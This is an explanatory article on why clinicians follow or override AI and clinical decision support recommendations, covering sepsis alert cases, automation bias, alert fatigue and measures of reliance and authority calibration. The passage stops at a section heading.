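# When clinicians hesitate to override AI recommendations: causes, authority calibration and remedies

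## What happens when a clinician disagrees with an AI recommendation and follows it anyway?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician an alert, a score, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation for a patient. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that doctors should not combine. Others use machine learning, which derives predictions from the records or images of past patients. Hospitals generally present the output as advice, and the clinician may override it by acting against the recommendation or declining the action it calls for. Clinicians sometimes follow recommendations they believe are wrong, and they also reject ones that are right. Either error can harm a patient, so the aim is appropriate override, meaning an override that was the better choice given what the clinician could know at the time, whatever the outcome.

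### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment matters, so hospitals often pair a computer alert for sepsis with a protocol, a fixed list of steps that staff should take at once.

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, recalls an elderly patient with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis while he was listening to the ambulance report. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift's nurses, told him to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her failing kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid and that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician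 who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* gives a different ending, in which the physician intervened and the patient then received a slow infusion of fluids. A hospital spokesperson declined to comment on the case but told Scientific American that AI supports the judgement of care teams and does not supersede it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public register of such episodes, lists the alert's developer as unknown and gives no firm date. Neither press account mentions whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been correct, in which case the mistake was in a protocol that prescribed the usual fluids for a patient who could not tolerate them.

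Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed an AI alert for sepsis that she was sure was wrong. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays what she told the Wall Street Journal in 2023. She believed the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia, but she said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the system had flagged a patient. She would have needed a physician's approval to override it, and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although doing so could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

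UC Davis described its rules differently. The medical center told the Journal that it recommends the steps after an alert but does not require them, and that it does not discipline nurses for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who feels strongly that a step makes no sense should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. The two descriptions may be closer than they look, because being expected to contact the physician can feel much like needing permission. UC Davis Health's web page *Artificial intelligence* leaves the final call about medical decisions to "doctors and their patients", a phrase that omits nurses, although the reply to the Journal had included them.

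Both accounts come from the nurses themselves, and neither hospital's reply addresses the patient involved. Beebe is also a nurses' union representative, and the unions campaign on this subject. Her doubt about the alert had some basis. National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) says the sepsis alerts on her unit came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Epic's sepsis model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Epic responds that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that it has since released a better-performing version.

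However, neither the tool's weak average performance nor one negative test shows whether an override would have been appropriate in this case. Leukaemia distorts the white-cell count, a common sign of infection, but it also makes infection more likely, and a blood draw does little harm compared with missing sepsis. The answer depends on how probable sepsis was given everything Beebe could see, which her published account does not discuss. If her account is accurate, she followed the recommendation while still privately believing it was wrong, which is compliance without agreement.

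Other nurses describe similar restrictions. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, also reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has an interest in these results because it wants nurses to have the right to override AI without discipline, so the survey is better evidence that the restriction exists than of how common it is.

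### Which tools, and who receives their output

A sepsis alert is a kind of risk alert. The software recalculates a patient's risk from the vital signs, laboratory results and notes in the electronic record, and automatically sends a notification when the score passes a threshold. The notification often goes to nurses, who may have no authority to change the treatment set by the protocol. Hart received his alert as an instruction from his supervisor, so disagreeing with the software meant disobeying a colleague.

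Image-reading tools mark or classify findings on a radiograph, a scan or an endoscope picture. Their output usually goes to a specialist who has the same image open and can look again. Language-model advisers produce text. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, for example, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record, and other tools draft messages or suggest a diagnosis. The text often goes to the doctor who asked for it, who has to go back to the record or the patient to check it. Prescribing alerts, a third and much older group, appear on the doctor's screen when a drug order conflicts with a rule.

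According to AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, such tools commonly change the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output. This arrangement relies on reviewers having information that the software lacks, and they often do. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models work mostly from the electronic record and never receive much of what staff observe, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. But reviewers must also notice errors consistently and act on them, and AHRQ cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

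### Three failures behind the same entry in the record

When a system recommends the wrong treatment and the patient receives it, the hospital's record normally contains the recommendation and the order that followed, but seldom what the clinician believed at the time. At least three different failures can produce the same two entries.

The clinician may not have noticed the error. Psychologists who study automation call the usual cause automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a standard definition of the term as the use of automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing." The bias leads to errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses a problem because the system gave no warning. Automation complacency is a related tendency to monitor a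 system poorly because it is so reliable.

Lyell and colleagues produced both kinds of error in an experiment. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the system flagged the dangerous drug, in others it missed it and raised a false alarm over a safe one, and in the rest it gave no support. The researchers warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the alerts against a built-in drug reference.

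| Alerts the students received | Cases in which they missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which they withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the mistakes that the students made without alerts, but incorrect alerts made them perform much worse than they did without any. Interruptions and more complex cases made no significant difference. The participants were students in a simulation rather than experienced prescribers, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell how many withheld the safe drug because they believed the false alarm and how many did so only as a precaution.

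When a clinician doesn't notice the AI's error, the remedy has to make the error easier to see. The clinician could record an assessment before the output appears, or the alert could display the findings that triggered it. A broader right to override would not help, because the clinician has seen no reason to use it. Checking the information can also fail to reveal the error. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

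In persuasion, by contrast, the clinician forms a correct view, reads the AI's output and comes to believe its wrong answer. Detecting this, like measuring reliance on AI in general, requires the clinician's judgement from both before and after the advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded both. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and were correct in 379 of them. In the other 104, they did not adopt the AI's answer and were correct in only 33.

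Across the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after receiving the AI's advice and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. Only 13 of those 46 began with a disagreement, so clinicians abandoned at most 13 correct diagnoses because the AI disagreed. A general warning to distrust the tool would have been a poor remedy because it would have put several hundred corrections at risk. Clinicians who are open to persuasion need better information for deciding when to accept the tool's advice, such as its accuracy on similar patients and regular feedback on cases where they changed their minds.

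Beebe's case fits neither description, because by her account she had noticed the problem and the alert had not changed her mind. More training in the psychology of automation, or a better explanation of the score, might have helped her argue with a physician, but it would not have changed the rule she believed she had to follow. Clinicians who comply without agreeing need a clear written right to decline, a doctor they can reach within minutes, and protection when a reasonable override turns out badly. Hart had no such arrangement either, but a physician with the authority to change the plan happened to be within earshot.

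The field's terminology tends to blur this distinction. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes commission errors as cases in which clinicians follow incorrect advice "despite possessing contradictory clinical information". If the alert was wrong, Beebe's blood draw would count as automation bias under that description, but not under the definition Lyell and colleagues use, because she had not let the alert replace her own assessment. The narrower definition is more useful because a hospital that attributes a case like Beebe's to automation bias will tell the nurse to be more vigilant when she was already vigilant.

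Records also don't show when agreement with the AI is harmless. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in treatment decisions, the most common form of agreement was confirmation, in which the AI's output matched the clinician's existing plan. Less often, a clinician had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. Both would look like following the AI in a log of orders, although the AI supplied the decision only in the second case.

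### Why clinicians dismiss most drug-interaction alerts

Clinicians' hesitation to override AI may seem odd, because doctors routinely reject computer warnings. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers overrode 60.2 percent of them, even though the system's managers had already removed many of the less important warnings.

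The volume of alerts explains much of why clinicians dismiss them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in a single year for 9,111 patients, or about eleven per patient. When most warnings concern a risk the prescriber has already considered, or a combination the patient has taken for years, dismissing them becomes a habit that extends to warnings that matter, a pattern known as alert fatigue.

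Many overrides are sound, but wrongly rejecting good advice is also a documented hazard. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. When prescribers had appropriately overridden an alert with a promise to monitor the patient, however, only 35.5 percent did so. At a site with a newly installed commercial system, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found that prescribers overrode 87 percent of high-priority alerts and that only 0.5 percent of those overrides were justified on chart review.

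This is consistent with the experience of Hart and Beebe, because overriding a drug interaction alert is different from overriding a sepsis alert. A doctor who dismisses an interaction alert continues with their own plan. They have the authority to prescribe, they select a reason from a short list, and usually no colleague is involved. A nurse who rejects a sepsis alert has to stop a plan already under way, perhaps against a supervisor, and will have to answer for the delay if the patient does have sepsis. The same clinician could therefore dismiss twenty warnings in a morning and still follow a recommendation they disagree with when it comes with a protocol.

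*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 123,914 prescriptions that rule-based software flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The share of prescriptions stopped varied widely by type of alert. Doctors could ignore a reminder, and only 0.99 percent of prescriptions that triggered one were stopped. A warning required them to revise the prescription or document a reason for keeping it, and 54.2 percent were stopped. A mandatory alert required them to revise the prescription before the system would issue it, and 96.91 percent were stopped. These differences do not isolate the effect of making an override harder, because the hospital set different alert levels for different types of error. Doubtful doses mostly triggered warnings, while doubtful indications triggered reminders.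 The mandatory figure is also high largely because the software required a revision. Even when a prescription was stopped, the doctor may not have agreed with the alert, since revising an order may be less trouble than justifying it.

Frequent false alarms do not always lead staff to dismiss alerts, either. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests the systems rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams.

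## What is authority calibration, and how can it be measured?

Melissa Beebe doubted her sepsis alert, but whether she could act on that doubt depended on hospital rules, or at least on her understanding of them. Researchers have studied people's judgements about software for decades, mostly under the heading of trust, but have paid less attention to the rules for acting on those judgements. "Authority calibration" and "psychological alignment" are convenient names for this less-studied area, though neither term appears to have a settled definition in the literature. Working definitions can draw on three established ideas: trust calibration, the difference between formal and real authority, and epistemic authority.

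### Trust, reliance and authority

Most research on trust in automation goes back to a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) quotes the review's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, so an observer can see it directly. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available.

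Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes how too much trust leads to misuse, in which people follow the AI when they should not, and too little leads to disuse, in which they ignore it when it would have helped.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) defines authority as the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organisation attaches to a system's outputs. A sepsis score, for example, gets its authority from a hospital rule about what staff must do once the score passes a threshold, rather than from holding a rank like a charge nurse's.

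The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) applies the distinction to workplaces that use AI and imagines two firms with the same software. In one, supervisors receive the AI's recommendations and frontline workers receive instructions. In the other, frontline workers see the recommendations with explanations and may override them. Adam Hart's emergency department worked like the first firm when the charge nurse passed the sepsis alert on to him as an order.

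Someone with the formal right to decide can also have little influence over the decision in practice. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Human approval is meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate the decision. A doctor who has one minute to sign off an AI-drafted plan has formal authority over it but perhaps little real authority.

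Epistemic authority is the weight a person gives a source's statement because they think the source knows better, whether or not a rule requires it. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma note that one strand of the debate over such disagreements asks when a clinician is justified in deferring to the AI. The answer depends on how much epistemic authority the system should have. An AI that persuades a clinician does so through epistemic authority. By her own account, Beebe gave the alert very little of it, but the alert still determined what she did.

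### Two working definitions

Authority calibration can mean giving the AI and the clinician weight and decision rights that match their competence on the case at hand. Unlike trust calibration, which describes one person's attitude, it describes an arrangement among staff, software and rules, and either can be good while the other is poor.

Suppose a nurse on a leukaemia ward has learned that the sepsis alert is right for about one in ten of the patients it flags there, compared with four in ten elsewhere in the hospital. She rightly trusts it less on her ward. However, the protocol prescribes the same steps on every ward, and she may not stop them without a physician. Her trust is well calibrated, but the alert's authority is not, because it carries the same force on her ward even though it is right less often there.

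This does not mean she should be free to ignore the alert, because a one-in-ten chance of sepsis may well justify a blood test. It may not justify giving a large volume of fluid to a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it. Hospitals therefore have to assign decision rights separately for each action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* distinguishes permission to recommend, execute, approve, stop or escalate, and suggests delegating routine, reversible actions more freely than risky ones. A hospital could let the alert trigger the blood test automatically and leave the decision about fluids to a clinician.

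Clinicians can also be given too much authority. The prescribers who dismissed most high-priority drug interaction alerts, almost always without justification, were free to do so. Better calibration would probably have given those alerts more weight.

A working definition of psychological alignment is the fit between how free a clinician feels to act on their own judgement and the responsibility and decision rights they formally hold. On the formal side, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) defines authority as permission to commit an organisation to something, and accountability as the obligation to explain oneself to a forum that can question and evaluate one's conduct. A nurse is poorly aligned if she believes she needs permission to decline a step that hospital policy lets her decline. That may have been Beebe's position, if UC Davis described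 its policy accurately. A nurse is also poorly aligned if she must answer for a step she had no right to stop, and reassurance would not help her because the rule itself is at fault.

Measuring alignment takes at least two kinds of evidence. Researchers would ask staff whether they may decline a named action without permission, and compare the answers with the written policy and with what happened to colleagues who declined. National Nurses United asked nurses in a survey whether they could override the algorithm, but the published results do not include a comparison with their employers' rules. Espinal Maya proposes a 36-item questionnaire on how organisations design work around AI, with one section on who holds decision authority. The questionnaire still needs validation in the field, and only 14 of the 120 papers in the accompanying review provided direct evidence on the subject.

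### Competence on the case at hand

Authority calibration also needs an estimate of who is more likely to be right about a particular patient. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the standard rule for systems that assign each case either to a person or to a model. If all mistakes cost the same, the case should go to the person when

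P(person is right | x) > P(model's best answer is right | x),

where x is the information available to the system.

Many designs consider only how likely the AI is to be right, displaying its confidence and encouraging users to doubt it when confidence is low. Ma and colleagues object that the user may be even less likely to be right on such a case, so they also estimated the user's likelihood of being right. They recorded each participant's decisions on a few sample cases, fitted simple decision rules to them, and let the participant correct the rules. They then used the rules to predict how well the participant would do on cases resembling the new one. In an experiment with 293 people, designs based on both estimates produced more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone. However, the task was to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from a short list of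 facts, and the AI had all the same facts.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that whatever assigns cases must be able to tell which ones the person handles better and which ones the AI does. That becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe, as clinicians often do. If the dialysis catheter that Hart found was missing from the data behind the alert, no calculation on those data could have identified him as the better judge of whether to give the patient fluids. A hospital can decide in advance who has the final say on each type of case, but it will also need a way for clinicians to act on what they find at the bedside.

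### Three decisions and two measures

In experiments on reliance, the participant usually makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

Since each of the three can be right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first decision and the advice are the same, because these do not show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The other four patterns give two measures:

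- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair. They do not expect anyone to score 1 on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

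Suppose a clinician assesses 1,000 invented cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and never abandons an answer that the AI shares.

| Who was right before the clinician saw the advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 720 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 180 | 126 (switched) | 54 (stayed) |
| Only the clinician | 80 | 48 (stayed) | 32 (switched) |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 20 |
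| Total | 1,000 | 894 | 106 |

Relative AI reliance is 126/180, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 48/80, or 0.60. The final accuracy follows from the two measures and the number of cases of each kind:

(720 + 180 × 0.70 + 80 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 89.4%.

The advice helped a great deal, since the clinician alone would have been right in 80 percent of cases, but the AI alone would have been right in 90 percent. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for combinations that outperform both the person and the AI, and this one falls just short of the AI. With the same relative AI reliance, the clinician would have had to keep 55 of the 80 correct answers that the AI contradicted, instead of 48, to beat the AI.

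Judged by accuracy alone, the hospital would do slightly better if it ordered the clinician to follow the AI every time. Accuracy would be 90 percent, and relative AI reliance would rise to 1. But relative self-reliance would fall to 0, which shows that the hospital would lose the correct answer in all 80 cases where only the clinician was right. If the clinician handled every disagreement correctly, accuracy would be 98 percent.

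Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use a simpler method that compares only the advice with the final decision. By that method, the clinician followed 846 of the AI's 900 correct recommendations, or 94 percent. This figure is much higher than 0.70 because it includes 720 cases in which the clinician already agreed with the AI.

A single combined score can also mislead. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent and improved the overall score. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) as without them (40.0 percent). The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

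### Twenty decisions that the measures misread

In the invented example, the clinician gave up 32 correct decisions. Suppose the AI's advice changed the clinician's mind in 12 of them. In the other 20, the clinician still believed their first answer but followed the AI anyway, perhaps because a protocol required it or a supervisor expected it.

The three-step record is the same for all 32 cases, with a correct first decision, wrong advice and a wrong final decision. Identifying the 20 requires a record of what the clinician privately believed after seeing the advice. The clinician still held the correct view in 68 of the 80 cases (85 percent), so the relative self-reliance of 0.60 understates the quality of the clinician's judgement. If the clinician had acted on that view in the 20 cases, final accuracy would have been 91.4 percent, higher than the AI's alone.

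A freer right to override would not necessarily raise accuracy, because the clinician may also have made some of the 126 beneficial switches without believing in them. If there were 30 of these, a clinician who always acted on private belief would regain 20 correct decisions and lose 30, and accuracy would fall to 88.4 percent. To predict the effect of relaxing a rule, a hospital needs to know what clinicians believed both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

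The simplest way to find out is to add a fourth entry to the design. After the advice appears, the clinician records what they believe is correct, separately from what they order. The share of cases in which the two differ directly measures compliance without agreement.

The method could change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because someone who has just written that a treatment is wrong may find it harder to go ahead with it. Clinicians may also hesitate to document a disagreement that a manager could read later. Confidential questions about a random sample of alerts would reduce both problems, provided the clinician answers before learning the patient's outcome. Some studies already collect confidence ratings, but these are a weaker substitute, because low confidence after a switch could mean either that the clinician suppressed a disagreement or that the case was difficult.

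This difficulty rarely arises in laboratory studies. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were fake and earned a bonus for each correct answer. No supervisor or protocol constrained them, so they had every reason to enter what they believed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on novices like these. All the measurement approaches in the review rest on the assumption that the person controls the final decision, although Raees and Papangelis acknowledge elsewhere that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A study of authority in a hospital also has to measure who controls the final decision.

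### Newer measures of misuse, disuse and influence

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, use the same three steps to count misuse and disuse in diagnosis. They define misuse as abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and disuse as keeping a wrong answer when the AI's was right. The invented clinician has 32 cases of misuse and 54 of disuse. Disuse causes more errors, even though the clinician accepts correct advice at a higher rate (0.70) than they reject wrong advice (0.60), because cases where only the AI is right are more than twice as common as cases where only the clinician is right.

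Two further measures describe the clinician's general tendency. Deference is the share of disagreements in which the clinician adopts the AI's answer, and determination is the share in which the clinician does not. In the example, deference is 61 percent and determination is 39 percent. Cabitza and colleagues analysed six simulated diagnostic tasks with more than 300 medical professionals and found that determination averaged 72 percent and disuse was the larger problem.

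Their overall score for appropriate reliance can be low even for a clinician who is usually right. The numerator counts correct switches, correct refusals to switch, and agreements in which the clinician's confidence moved the right way, up when both were right and down when both were wrong. The denominator is every case. With no change in confidence, the invented clinician would score 0.17, which is "insufficient" on the published scale, despite being right 89.4 percent of the time. Also with no change in confidence, a clinician who resolved every disagreement correctly would score only 0.26, or "poor". A good score would require confidence to rise in many of the 720 cases of correct agreement, which is impossible for a clinician who was fully confident from the start.

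In the studies, the AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in 27 percent of cases. The average score across the six tasks was 0.28, which does not mean that the clinicians used the AI badly in 72 percent of cases.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) try to separate influence from agreement. They define influence as the capacity of the system's output to change a user's mind or their confidence in a decision. Their influence index is the agreement between the final decisions and the AI minus the agreement between the first decisions and the AI. In the invented example, simple agreement rises from 74 to 89.8 percent, although the published index uses a statistical measure of reliability instead of raw percentages. A companion measure compares the score for appropriate reliance with an expected baseline, so a large influence does not automatically count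 as good.

Across four medical case studies with 330 clinicians, final agreement with the AI was as high as 81 percent, but the highest influence index was only 0.27. Much of what looks like reliance on AI in a hospital's records may therefore come from clinicians who had already reached the same conclusion before seeing the AI's output.

Campagner and colleagues also criticise Schemmer's combined measure as uninformative because it can only be 0 or 1. This seems to be a misreading, since Schemmer and colleagues define the measure as a pair of values, each anywhere from 0 to 1. Only their separate test of whether the human and AI together outperform each alone gives a yes-or-no result. The influence index has a more serious limitation, which the older measures share. It is meant to capture changes of mind but is computed from decisions, so a clinician who complies without agreeing would count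 as influenced by the AI even if their opinion had not changed.

### Whether the AI is useful at all

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance often don't show when an AI is useful to clinicians. They say this is partly because the measures assume that the AI and the clinician are doing the same task and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's result.

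Treatment often falls between accepting and rejecting an AI recommendation. In both press accounts, Hart's patient finally received treatment that addressed the problem behind the alert without following the usual protocol. A measure that records only override or compliance would miss this compromise, which mattered to the patient.

An AI's wrong diagnosis can still help if it prompts a test or an earlier follow-up appointment that turns out to be valuable, but an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would count this as misuse. Clinicians may also use the AI in ways its designers did not plan, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues. A tool that performs well as a second opinion in an experiment may be useless on a ward if its output appears only after the doctor has entered the order.

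Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep using reliance measures, but in studies that resemble clinical work, for example by having radiologists write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient. Their objection is strongest for complex treatment plans and much weaker for a single required step, such as deciding whether to draw blood after an alert. It suggests that a study of sepsis alerts should record the blood test, the antibiotics and the fluids as separate decisions, along with the clinician's own opinion on each. Hart, for example, objected to the fluids, and neither press account reports that he objected to the other steps.

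## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Reported rates vary widely, partly because some count all readings and others count only those in which the AI was wrong. In one trial, wrong AI advice displaced a correct diagnosis in fewer than one in 400 of all readings, including the great majority in which the AI was right. In another experiment, inexperienced radiologists misjudged four out of five mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

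A clinician who follows wrong advice may have missed the error, may have had a correct opinion that the AI changed, or may have complied without agreeing. The experiments also differ in whether they can distinguish these cases.

### Counting readings, errors and contradicted answers

The lowest figure comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a crossover trial in which readers diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, while 477 diagnoses that were wrong without the AI were right with it. Those 12 are 0.2 percent of all assisted readings but 10 percent of those in which the AI was wrong. A hospital estimating the tool's total harm needs the first percentage, which is low mainly because the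 AI was seldom wrong. The second better reflects how readers responded to wrong advice. Neither shows what readers privately thought of the AI's answers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The analysis classed each estimate as above or below 25 percent. In 560 assisted assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, and in 38 of those cases their first judgement had been correct. Those 38 cases are 7 percent of all 560 assessments, a rate that understates how often experts followed wrong advice when it contradicted their correct judgement. Time pressure did not change the rate but appeared to make the errors larger. That comparison is only descriptive, because too little data remained after filtering for the planned statistical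 tests.

A more informative rate is calculated only from cases in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 written questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported the answer before giving their final one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

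In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases and abandoned it in 17, which gives a relative self-reliance of 64.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 51 to 78 percent, because there were so few cases.

Like the clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' tasks, the physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. In 171 decisions, only CORA was right. The physicians adopted its answer in 110 of these and made errors in the other 61 that the advice could have prevented. Based on the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5 percent of all decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by always copying it.

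Chanda and colleagues recorded both answers, so their study can identify correct opinions that physicians gave up. It cannot show whether any physician gave one up while still believing it, though nothing in the set-up pressured them to. The physicians worked with Llama-4 Scout, a weaker model than some others the researchers tested. With GPT-5, CORA correctly answered 93.0 percent of a larger set of similar questions. Clinicians get fewer wrong answers from a stronger model, but they may be no better at rejecting the ones they do get.

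### When the advice arrives first

Many hospital tools display their output before the clinician has formed an opinion. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this arrangement in an early experiment, *Do as AI say*, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant read eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

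In a study by Gaube and colleagues, inaccurate advice made both radiologists and other physicians much less accurate, whatever its supposed source. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not change how accurately they diagnosed. Gaube and colleagues labelled 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians "susceptible" because they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate. Another 28 percent of the radiologists and 17 percent of the other physicians gave the right diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate.

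"Every time" meant only two X-rays, however, and nobody read them without advice. Some participants would presumably have missed the same findings unaided, since several cases required spotting disease in places where readers often overlook it, such as the tops of the lungs. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy depended on the advice, but not how many physicians would have been right without it.

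A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced the highest rates. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

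| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones, so it exaggerates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, compared with 2.3 percent in the lung pathology trial. Radiologists might soon learn to doubt a real product that was wrong so often, although those in this study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

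With language models, consulting the AI may be optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

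Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gaps on the other three were twice as large, at about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the first-choice diagnosis.

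According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include physicians who did not consult it. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice in the control group. The scores also don't show what physicians thought before reading the advice, so a physician who missed an error looks the same as one who abandoned a correct diagnosis.

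### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

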